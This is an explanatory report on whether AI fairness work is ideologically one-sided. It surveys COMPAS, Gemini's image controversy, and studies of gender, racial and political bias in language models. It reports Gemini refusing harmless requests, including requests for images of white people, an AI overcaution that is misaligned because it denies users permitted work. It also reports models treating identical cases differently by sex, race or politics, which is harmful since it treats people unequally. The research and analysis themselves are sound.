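# Is the AI fairness and bias agenda ideologically one-sided in which groups it protects?

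## What is the dispute about, and how did AI fairness become a partisan issue?

AI fairness is a field of research, company practice and law that aims to stop AI systems from disadvantaging social groups. People in the field measure, for example, whether a hiring tool ranks women below men with the same record, or whether a face-analysis program fails more often on dark skin, and try to correct the disparities they find. Since late 2022, a growing number of critics, most of them on the American right, have criticized this fairness agenda as one-sided. The best known include the researcher David Rozado and the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York that publishes some of his work.

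Critics charge that people who promise to fight AI bias choose which groups to protect from it. In the critics' view, these people check whether AI systems wrong women and racial or sexual minorities but seldom check whether the same systems wrong men, white people, conservatives or the poor, and they sometimes build in a preference for the groups they care about. The critics argue that a ban on discrimination is itself discriminatory if it covers only some people.

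Defenders reply that the work focuses on groups for which there is evidence of harm. AI systems learn from the records of societies in which some groups face structural disadvantage, meaning lasting disadvantage that institutions and history produced and that individual prejudice alone does not explain. The systems tend to repeat this pattern, and a developer who ignores group differences leaves it in place. On this view, treating groups alike when their situations are unequal is a choice that favours those already ahead.

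Critics make three claims that need different evidence. The first is that AI systems treat groups unequally, which anyone can test by changing the sex or race in a text and checking whether the answer changes, as Rozado has done. The second is that researchers and companies studied race and gender closely but neglected political slant, a model's systematic tendency to favour one political side in its answers. The third is that ideology decides which groups research and law protect, including in Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. A chatbot could favour women slightly without anyone having intended it, and a list of protected groups could rest on good reasons even if the people who wrote it all voted the same way.

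### What fairness can mean

A protected group is one defined by a trait, such as race or sex, that a law, policy or test protects. American law recognises two kinds of discrimination against such groups. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of the protected trait, as when an employer discards a résumé because it has a woman's name on it. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that does not refer to the trait produces worse outcomes for one group without sufficient justification. The standard example is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required high-school diplomas for certain jobs. The requirement excluded far more Black than white applicants, and the company could not show that it was related to the work.

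Computer scientists use a related pair of standards. Individual fairness means that similar people get similar decisions whatever their group. Group fairness means that outcomes or error rates are equal across groups. These standards can conflict. For example, if incomes differ between two groups, a lender that approves the same share of each will reject some applicants from one group while accepting people with the same finances from the other.

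*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) links individual fairness with equal treatment and group fairness with affirmative action, which it says sometimes requires treating people differently. This is a critic's interpretation, and it is narrow because an auditor can compare error rates between groups without treating anyone differently. The paper itself recommends both hiding sex and ethnicity from the AI and monitoring results by group.

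### The COMPAS dispute

These standards came into public conflict in 2016 over COMPAS, a program made by the company Northpointe that estimates whether a criminal defendant will offend again. Its scores are based on 137 questions about matters such as criminal record, family and friends, but not race. For ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of black defendants had been labelled higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 47.7% of white defendants had been labelled lower risk, compared with 28.0% of black defendants. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score after the reporters adjusted for criminal history, later offending, age and gender.

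Northpointe answered that a score should mean the same thing for everyone, and that its scores did. An analysis in The Washington Post (2016) supports this claim. Among defendants with a score of seven, 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants reoffended, so a judge could interpret the score without considering race.

Both sides' figures were correct, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed how that was possible. In the Broward data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When base rates differ like this, a tool whose warnings are equally reliable in both groups must have unequal error rates. In an invented example, two groups of 100 people contain 50 and 20 reoffenders, and a tool catches 80% of the reoffenders in each. In both groups, 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people who don't reoffend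 in the first group (20%), and 4 of the 80 in the second (5%).

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 40 | 16 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
| People it flags wrongly | 10 | 4 |
| Non-reoffenders | 50 | 80 |
| Share of non-reoffenders it flags wrongly | 20% | 5% |

An innocent member of the first group runs four times the risk of a wrong flag, although the tool works equally well in both groups by two sensible measures. Chouldechova's formula gives the same result:

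share wrongly flagged = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

In this formula, p is the group's base rate, v is the share of flagged people who do reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders the tool flags. If v and c are both 0.8, the last two factors multiply to 0.2 in either group. The first factor is 1 in a group where half the people reoffend and 0.25 in a group where a fifth do, so the formula gives 20% for the first group and 5% for the second.

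Equalising the share of non-reoffenders who are wrongly flagged would mean either catching fewer reoffenders in the first group or making flags less reliable in the second. If the tool lowered that share to 5% in the first group and kept its flags there 80% reliable, it could catch only 10 of the group's 50 reoffenders. Raising the share to 20% in the second group would mean wrongly flagging 12 more people, and a flag would then be right only 50% of the time in that group, compared with 80% in the first.

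*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions: scores match true probabilities in each group, the average score of people who reoffend is the same in each group, and so is the average score of people who do not. It proves that a scoring method, however sophisticated, can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Even meeting them approximately requires something close to one of those cases. The result also applies to human judges.

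So the argument over COMPAS had no purely technical answer. Someone has to decide whether it matters more that a score means the same thing for people of every race, or that people who do not reoffend face the same risk of being labelled high risk. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The base rates are also open to argument. They count new charges, so if police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the gap between 51% and 39% partly reflects policing. Rozado cites the same mathematics as an example of conflict between individual and group fairness. But both sides of the COMPAS dispute were comparing groups, though Northpointe's standard is closer to the idea that a person's race should not change how a judge reads the score.

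### From face analysis to "woke AI"

In 2016 the dispute was mainly between journalists, a vendor and statisticians. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Error rates reached about 35% for darker-skinned women and stayed below 1% for lighter-skinned men. This was an easier case than COMPAS because a company could improve its results for dark-skinned women without making them worse for anyone else. Gebru joined Google in 2018 and, as She Writes AI's *Warnings Ignored* recounts, led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell.

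The Biden administration made AI fairness federal policy. Its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, included protection from algorithmic discrimination as one of five principles. An executive order in October 2023 then told agencies to address such discrimination in areas including criminal justice, housing and public benefits. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Six months later he signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an order limiting which chatbots federal agencies may buy.

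By then complaints about chatbots were more than two years old. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and on 20 December the software engineer Brian Chau wrote about its left-wing bias in UnHerd (2022). Rozado had suggested that the bias came from training text in which establishment sources were over-represented. Chau put more emphasis on OpenAI's filter for hateful content. Its developers had trained it partly on sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish", which counted as hateful when the subject was a demographic group and as safe when it was an object. Chau expected such a filter to suppress true statistics about groups, but did not test this. He found no overt partisans among the filter's developers and instead blamed discrimination law, citing a paper with an OpenAI co-author that used the law's "protected classes" as a starting point for thinking about bias in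 language models. The claim that the choice of protected groups is ideological therefore appeared within three weeks of ChatGPT's release.

### Gemini's images

A set of pictures made the complaint famous. Google added image generation to its chatbot Gemini at the start of February 2024, and within three weeks users had posted images of the Founding Fathers as black men, a woman as pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era. Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024) adds that the tool often thwarted requests for pictures of white people. The New York Times' *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024), an opinion column, collected further reports that Gemini turned down requests for groups specified as white but not for those of other races, and answered a request for a Norman Rockwell image with a lecture on harmful stereotypes.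 Gemini's written answers also caused trouble, such as its reply that it was difficult to say whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm.

Google paused the generation of images of people, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "shown bias" and were completely unacceptable. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and those who ask for football players probably don't want to see only one ethnicity. Researchers had found that many image collections contain mostly white people or show most doctors as men. But the tuning did not account for requests where a range is plainly wrong. Raghavan wrote that someone who asked for a white veterinarian with a dog should have got one, and that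 the model had separately become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

Critics did not believe the images were an accident. For *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, Block and Reingold (2024) interviewed former employees, who blamed a culture that put diversity ahead of good products and said engineers had to list the "DEI impact" of even tiny software fixes. Much of this testimony concerns hiring at Google, though, and Google's investment arm called the most prominent witness's claims baseless. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, at first attributed the images to a fear of bad press. He changed his mind after seeing the AI's written answers, because they seemed to share a consistent viewpoint, and he called on Google to remove employees who used the company for a political programme. Thompson also quoted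 the statistician Nate Silver, who said that asking for Vikings is an ordinary request that any tester should have tried.

Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed, faulted the company for much the same reason. In an essay for TIME, she argued that AI ethics starts with a list of foreseeable uses, including historical scenes, and that Google had applied a "one size fits all" rule. She suspected that a component designed to show darker skin tones was acting on every request in the same way. Mitchell has a stake in this interpretation, since she says Google forced her out over a paper on the dangers of language models. Google told TIME that it fired her for breaking its code of conduct.

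The pictures themselves suggest a crude fix, since nobody with a progressive programme has a reason to depict Nazi soldiers as black. The refusals are harder to explain, because excess caution would not make a model refuse requests for white people while accepting the same requests for other races. That is disparate treatment, whatever Google intended. Mitchell's essay offers a likely cause: the developers guarded against pro-white bias because it was an easily foreseen embarrassment, but did not foresee the reverse. This supports part of the critics' case, that attention to bias at Google ran mostly in one direction, but it does not show that anyone there set out to slight white people.

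### What the critics object to

The people who took up the cause have different complaints. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen objects to censorship. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he argued that "trust and safety" rules on social media first targeted egregious content, then spread under pressure from governments and activists, and that controls on AI would expand in the same way. Elon Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson in April 2023 that developers were training AI to lie for the sake of political correctness, and promised a "maximum truth-seeking AI" of his own.

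Developers of "uncensored" open models, which anyone can download and alter, want people to be able to choose between models with different viewpoints. Eric Hartford, who retrains open models on data with the refusals removed, argued in the blog post *Uncensored Models* (2023) that mainstream systems reflect the outlook of American popular culture and that every interest group deserves its own model. Thompson similarly argues that Google may give its models any viewpoint it likes, so long as open alternatives can compete.

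Republican officials have used their legal powers against the companies. In March 2025 Representative Jim Jordan subpoenaed 16 technology firms to learn whether the Biden administration had pressed them to "censor lawful speech" in their AI products. That July, Missouri Attorney General Andrew Bailey demanded internal records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, according to his office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*. Bailey objected that three chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, which he considered both censorship and a possible deception of consumers. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* called this the logical opposite of Jordan's complaint, since it faults the companies for restraining their models too little. Bailey's letters also applied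 the kind of government pressure over chatbots' answers that Jordan was investigating.

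## Do AI systems treat groups unequally, and whom do they favour?

Researchers usually study this question with a swap test, which changes only the group named in a text. They have used it on content moderation, jokes, hiring, loans and moral judgement, and most tests show unequal treatment. When recent commercial models treat groups unequally, they usually favour women and, less consistently, racial minorities. Many of the gaps are small, though, and some models and tasks show the opposite pattern.

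### OpenAI's moderation filter in 2023

Rozado (2023), in *Danger in the Machine*, tested OpenAI's hate-speech filter as it stood in January 2023. He combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 derogatory sentences, and ran them all through the filter for each group. The filter was more likely to label a sentence hateful if it was about women than if it was about men. It also flagged sentences about liberals more often than those about conservatives, and sentences about Democrats more often than those about Republicans.

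Rozado measured these gaps by the share of variation in the filter's scores associated with the group named. That share was 7.8% for women and men, with differences between sentences accounting for the rest. It was 6.6% for ideology and 2.4% for party. The ideology figure covers eight labels (including both "leftists" and "liberals") and the party figure covers four, so neither measures the gap between a single pair.

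Rozado thinks the filter mostly protected groups that the left regards as vulnerable, but he reports exceptions. The filter gave little protection to the elderly, the poor and the less educated. The gap between the parties does not fit this pattern either, since few people consider Democrats a disadvantaged group. His ranking also placed white people just above Native Americans, and "non-disabled" people well above Christians. This suggests that the filter reacted partly to words that often appear in hateful text, such as "disabled", whatever the sentence meant.

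Another possible explanation is that the filter reflects patterns in real hate speech. If the abuse in its training examples targeted women more often than men, the filter would learn that an insult to women is more likely to be hateful. Insults to political parties are also a normal part of political argument, so the filter may have learned to treat them as less hateful. Rozado's artificial sentences cannot distinguish this explanation from a deliberate choice by OpenAI to protect some groups more. That would require comparing the filter's errors on real posts about each group. Under either explanation, the treatment would still be unequal, because the same sentence would get a different label depending on whom it insulted.

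### Later tests of moderation and refusal

Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes ran a much larger test in 2025, comparing how seven systems treated 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The systems included OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the systems agreed more closely about race, gender and sexual orientation than about class, education and personal interests. They also varied widely in how they treated statements about Christians. The study measured agreement between systems, so it does not show whether they protect women more than men. But it fits one of Rozado's exceptions, in that whether a system flags an insult to the less educated depends a good deal on which company built it.

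The direction of unequal treatment is clearer in refusals. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, asked five models for jokes that a member of one group tells about another, then reversed the roles. Some of the 80 request templates were harmless and others openly hostile. The models refused more often when the joke came from the more privileged group. The table gives the difference in refusal rates between the two versions, in percentage points, with the group the models protected more named first in each pair.

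| Pair of groups | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor and wealthy | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Disabled and able-bodied | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| Gay and straight | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Female and male | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
| Black and white | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |

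These pairs have the largest gap in each category, so they show the extremes. They support the critics' complaint about men and white people but not their complaint about the poor, whom three of the five models protected more than almost any other group. The pattern also resembles a common human norm that jokes about the powerful are more acceptable than jokes about the weak.

Kim and colleagues included Grok, made by Musk's company xAI, to see whether a less restricted model would treat groups evenly. Its refusals were mostly even, apart from the 25-point gap on race, but its judgements of intent were not. The researchers gave the models jokes that mentioned no group and asked whether the teller meant well, scoring "malicious" as 1 and "benign" as −1. A version of Grok 4 rated white people joking to black listeners 0.34 points more malicious than black people joking to white listeners. The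 gap was 0.20 for GPT-4o and 0.47 for Claude. Loosening a model's refusals therefore does not necessarily remove the assumptions behind them.

### Hiring and other selections

Unequal treatment matters more when a model helps to decide who gets a job. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked who was better qualified. Each pair appeared twice with the names exchanged, so neither sex had better CVs overall. In about 30,700 decisions across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 chose women more often than men. An average that high means the models chose the woman both times in at least 14% of pairs, switching CVs when the names were exchanged.

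The preference rose to 58.9% when the CVs also stated each candidate's sex, and disappeared when Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels and balanced the labels between the sexes. When the models scored CVs one at a time, women averaged slightly higher, but the difference was negligible and not statistically significant for any individual model. An employer who has a model score applicants separately would therefore see little of this effect, while one who asks it to choose between two similar finalists could see much more. The order of the CVs mattered more than the candidates' sex. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time.

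In his January 2026 report for the Manhattan Institute, Rozado extended the design to 20 models and 24 kinds of decision. Half of the decisions benefited the person chosen, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place. In these, the models chose women 56.4% of the time, although the two medical scenarios showed no significant difference. In unfavourable decisions, such as layoffs and evictions, they chose men 51.3% of the time. The only significant gap among these was in a relationship conflict, where the models blamed men more often.

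The ethnicity results were weaker. The models chose white candidates less often for favourable outcomes, but the difference was extremely small and disappeared when Rozado removed the ethnicity field and left only the names. Order again mattered about as much as sex, with the models choosing the first person listed in 57.2% of favourable decisions. These experiments show a preference for women in side-by-side choices, but little evidence that current models penalise white applicants on a large scale.

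*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports more evidence that race affects models' decisions. The researchers looked for hidden biases, meaning influences on a decision that a model does not mention when it explains its reasoning. They had a language model suggest attributes that might matter, created pairs of applications that differed in one of them, and checked whether seven models decided differently on interviews, loans and university admissions.

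Arcuschin and colleagues detected 22 gender biases, all favouring women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all favouring minorities. These 43 findings are not independent, because many come from different tests of the same model, such as one that changes a pronoun and another that changes a first name. In hiring, the preferred group's interview rate was about 3 to 5 percentage points higher. The researchers consider such figures lower bounds because their statistical rules are strict.

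Their method leaves out biases that the models state openly. If a model cites an attribute in more than 30% of the decisions that change, the method discards that attribute, and the published results do not report the direction of the effect. This matters most for Grok 4.1 Fast, which mentioned race in 67.5% of its ordinary answers in one test, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions decisions, Grok sometimes counted an applicant's background as a positive contribution to diversity. The method would also exclude open bias against women or minorities. The hiring test covered only software engineering, so it cannot show whether the models also favour women in nursing or construction.

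### Moral judgement

Some of the largest gaps appear when models assess people's conduct. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,298 scenarios in which someone describes their own bad behaviour and asks for advice. Each scenario has one version with a male narrator and one with a female narrator. In conflicts between partners, ten recent models put the full blame on male narrators more often than on female ones, by 23 percentage points on average. GPT-5.4 fully blamed 90% of the men and 68% of the women. When the people in conflict were not partners, the average gap was 6 points.

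The larger figure is harder to interpret because the partner's sex changes along with the writer's, so a model may be reacting to a woman as the victim as much as to a man as the wrongdoer. Only the writer's sex changes in the conflicts outside relationships, which makes them cleaner evidence, but the bias they show is smaller.

Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, varied the victim instead. They asked ten models whether it would be acceptable to abuse or torture someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7. GPT-5.5 averaged 6.10 for abusing a man and 1.04 for abusing a woman. Claude Fable 5 had a much smaller gap in the same direction, averaging 5.06 and 4.79. Three models made no distinction, with two always rejecting the violence and one always accepting it. No model was significantly more willing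 to harm a woman. Companies wouldn't use a chatbot for anything like this scenario, but the results show that a model can apply very different standards to men and women.

### Evidence of bias against women and minorities

The clearest counter-evidence concerns black men. An and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100, with qualifications assigned at random. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' article for VoxDev, reports that all five gave women higher scores but most gave black men lower scores than white men. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored black women 0.38 points higher than white men, white women 0.22 points higher and black men 0.30 points lower. If employers advanced everyone who scored at least 80, black men's chances would fall by 1.4 percentage points.

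A test that compared only black with white applicants, or only women with men, could miss this pattern because black women's advantage would partly cancel black men's disadvantage. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) offers weaker support for the pattern. In its résumé tests, one Gemini model marked down only black men for a human-resources job, but the result was exploratory and did not account for the number of comparisons made. Other models and jobs produced different patterns.

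Results for women also vary. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) asked open models to choose between equally qualified men and women for real job adverts, and most favoured men, especially for better-paid work. This is an exception to Rozado's finding that every model prefers women.

The wording of a job advert can also change whether women or men score higher. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs Applied*, asked six small open models to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to candidates with identical qualifications. When adverts stressed cooperation, women averaged 7.53 and men 7.11. When adverts used assertive words such as "competitive", women averaged 6.72 and men 6.85, though the drop in men's scores was not statistically significant.

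For race, the researchers compared adverts that welcomed under-represented groups with ones that used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which can signal a preference for people like the existing staff.

| Candidate | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |

White candidates had the lowest average score under both wordings. The exclusionary "cultural fit" wording lowered the scores of non-white candidates most, as Kitahara and Yamaguchi stress, but this mostly removed an advantage those candidates had under the inclusive adverts. The exclusionary wording did put white people ahead in a separate task, in which the models played job-seekers and rated their own interest. White personas averaged 7.42 and black personas 6.88.

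Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, gave small open models a sentence with a blank and two first names to choose from. The models tended to choose women's names, older names and popular names, with a weaker tendency to choose names common among white people. But being chosen was not always favourable, as women's names were an especially common choice for "recently got in a fight with a spouse". The order of the names again had the strongest influence, with the odds of choosing the first name between about 2.5 and 22 times those of choosing the second.

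In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models text in African American English and in standard American English without stating anyone's race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and more often recommended convicting them in hypothetical trials. The newest model in the study was GPT-4, released in 2023, so the result may not apply to current systems.

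### Why the results differ

How a model treats a group depends partly on how it learns that a person belongs to it. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Both models favoured women and African Americans when the prompt stated sex and background. When the prompt indicated these only through names, the preferences shrank, and GPT-4o's preference for women nearly vanished in English. Rozado's small ethnicity effect likewise depended on an explicit label, but the dialect study found bias against black speakers without one. A model may therefore show no bias against a group, or even favour it, when the group is named, and still treat its members worse because of an indirect cue.

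The measured bias also depends on the task. A forced choice between two nearly equal candidates can turn a tiny preference into a decision, while a separate score or a yes-or-no answer leaves more room for qualifications to determine the result. Huijzer and Chen found little bias when the same models only summarised the texts. A model that prefers women for promotions also does not necessarily choose men for layoffs, where Rozado found near parity.

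Models also differ in which groups they favour. Earlier studies that Huijzer and Chen review found that GPT-4 rated the CVs of ethnic minorities lower, while Claude 2 favoured minorities in a range of decisions. Bolzoni and Capraro found similar differences among newer models when they asked them who might have written a child's sentence about dolls or action figures. Two models attributed "masculine" sentences to girls more often than "feminine" sentences to boys, three did the reverse, and five showed no significant difference. So an employer can't assume that a published result applies to the model it uses.

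Most of these experiments use artificial documents. In Rozado's hiring study, for example, language models wrote the CVs, and the candidates were closely matched. This design isolates the effect of a name, but it makes the results a weaker guide to real applicant pools, where qualifications differ more and men and women may describe their work differently. The percentages are evidence that a preference exists, but they shouldn't be read as estimates of how many people lose jobs because of it.

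### Training text or overcorrection?

Researchers have proposed two main causes of unequal treatment. One is the text from which models first learn language, and the other is post-training, the later stages in which models learn from examples and ratings how to behave. Developers use post-training partly to reduce prejudice against women and minorities, and they may overcorrect, so that the model favours these groups. An and colleagues think both causes likely contribute. Rozado discusses both, along with hidden instructions and training data written by earlier models, but did not test any of these explanations.

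Some findings fit the explanation that these preferences come from training text. In Rozado's hiring study, the preference for women was stronger in professions that employ more women, which looks like a stereotype learned from descriptions of the world. Bolzoni and Capraro cite experiments in which people were also more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman. A model could learn that attitude from human writing without any developer trying to protect women.

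Overcorrection better explains why black candidates do well when a prompt states their race and worse when dialect suggests it. It also fits the scores under inclusive job adverts, a pattern that Kitahara and Yamaguchi call "prosocial overcorrection". But they compared finished models and adverts, not stages of training, so they named the pattern without establishing its cause.

The most direct evidence comes from Si and colleagues, who compared a base version of Qwen3-4B with post-trained versions. Post-training often increased the use of harsher language towards men and preserved the more sympathetic treatment of women. This supports the view that post-training overcorrects, or at least that it contributes to the difference in treatment. However, the study tested only one small model on moral advice, and base models are poor at following instructions, so their answers are harder to compare.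 Settling the question for hiring would require running the same swap test on several models before and after each stage of training.

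## Was political slant a neglected kind of bias, and what has been done about it?

Early research on AI bias concentrated on race and gender and hardly explored political bias, as the philosopher Uwe Peters pointed out in *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022). He argued that a hiring program can learn to reject conservatives or socialists in the same way that it learns to reject women. If past recruiters marked such applicants down, or if few people with their views work in the industry, their politics statistically predicts rejection. Even if a CV doesn't mention a party, volunteer work, a postcode or a slogan on social media can reveal an applicant's views.

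Peters expects political bias to be harder to catch than racial or gender bias because social norms against it are weaker. In one experiment he cites, Democrats and Republicans chose between two students for a scholarship. Most picked the student who shared their politics, even when the other had higher grades, and party influenced their choices more than race did. People who label training data could show the same bias without noticing. Applicants can't rely on keeping their politics private to avoid it, since a face-recognition algorithm in another study he cites could tell liberals from conservatives in 72% of pairs of photographs.

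One reply is that people choose their political views, and that some of those views harm others and deserve criticism. Peters agrees that some hostility between political opponents is normal and often justified in a democracy, and he allows that racial and gender bias may be more common, more harmful and more urgent. But he argues that political orientation is partly biological, and that hostility which is acceptable in a campaign also affects decisions where politics is irrelevant. The second point is more convincing because it holds even if people choose their views freely. A bank has no good reason to reject a borrower for being a socialist, even if a voter may reject a candidate for it. Peters notes that the EU protects people from discrimination over political belief, while Britain and many American states do not.

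Peters was concerned about decisions that treat people worse because of their politics. Rozado tested for something close to this and found that OpenAI's filter flagged insults to liberals more often than insults to conservatives. Most later researchers have instead studied the political slant of models' own answers. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) describes systematic studies of even this slant as limited compared with the work on gender and race.

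Slant matters partly because it can influence users. University of Washington researchers asked Democrats and Republicans to make political decisions with help from a standard, liberal or conservative version of ChatGPT. In both parties, people who used a biased version were more likely to lean towards its slant than those who used the standard one.

### How researchers measure slant

The first tests used multiple-choice political quizzes that place people on a left–right scale. In 2023 Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 of these quizzes, and 14 placed it on the left. In 2024 he gave 11 to 24 models, and most answered left of centre. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reviews this and similar work, and objects that such quizzes were designed for people and don't resemble the tasks people use models for.

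The format also affects the answers. A quiz makes the model pick "agree" or "disagree", whereas in ordinary use it might discuss the question without taking a side. Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that models' answers change when researchers remove the forced choice. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Chatterjee, 2026) tested eight open models on the Political Compass quiz in 300 variations and 14 languages. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the language, instructions and answer format all strongly influenced the results. A single quiz score is therefore weak evidence of a model's political direction compared with a lean that persists across hundreds of variations.

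In January 2025 Rozado tried to reduce this dependence on quizzes by combining four methods. He compared models' wording with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, classified the policies the models recommended, measured their sentiment towards public figures on each side, and gave them the usual questionnaires. Most models again leaned left. The three added methods don't force models to choose an answer, but they have other problems. For instance, a model may share vocabulary with Democrats because journalists and academics use the same words.

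Another approach is to ask users. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected about 180,000 ratings of models' answers from 10,007 Americans in 2025. The raters, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Hall works, a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral and led users to trust them more. These ratings measure perception, so they can't show whether an answer that seems slanted is also wrong. But conservative grievance is unlikely to explain the result, since many Democrats saw the same slant.

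In the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put the questions from that study to newer models. He limited answers to 30 words and recorded whether each contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. For example, it endorsed single-payer health care and abolishing the electoral college. Google's Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 57% and gave only left-leaning arguments in the other 43%.

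Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave wholly left-leaning answers even more often. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab presumably didn't want that result, so developers' politics can't fully explain slant. The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left because xAI trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their output.

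OpenAI and Google told Schaul that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more space to add context. The 30-word limit pushes a model towards picking a side, as a quiz does. But Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words, so the limit can't be the whole explanation.

### What the companies did

By then the companies had built tests of their own. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions covering 100 topics, each written from five political positions. The neutral question on immigration asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded". A second model grades the answers for five faults:

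- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

On a bias scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. Emotionally charged liberal questions made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did, so OpenAI's own data gives the critics some support.

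OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses is higher. Anthropic reports in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) that 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touch on politics, policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share is similar, OpenAI's estimate would amount to fewer than one in 500 political responses. That is far below Schaul's 80%, but he asked only about contested issues and counted any answer that gave one side. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI promises to keep monitoring its models for bias but publishes no newer scores.

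Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) applies the swap test to politics. Its researchers wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair asked for the same kind of help but took opposing political positions, and one pair concerned Democratic and Republican health policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers matched in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The table shows the results alongside Schaul's, which come from newer models.

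| Company | Even-handed pairs in Anthropic's test, 2025 | Answers in Schaul's test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Both sides in more than 90% |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | Left side only more often than right side only |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1), 94% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Left side only in 43%, both sides in 57% |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | Left side only in 80% |

A model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still give left-leaning answers to plain questions. This may be why Grok did well in Anthropic's test but leaned left in Schaul's.

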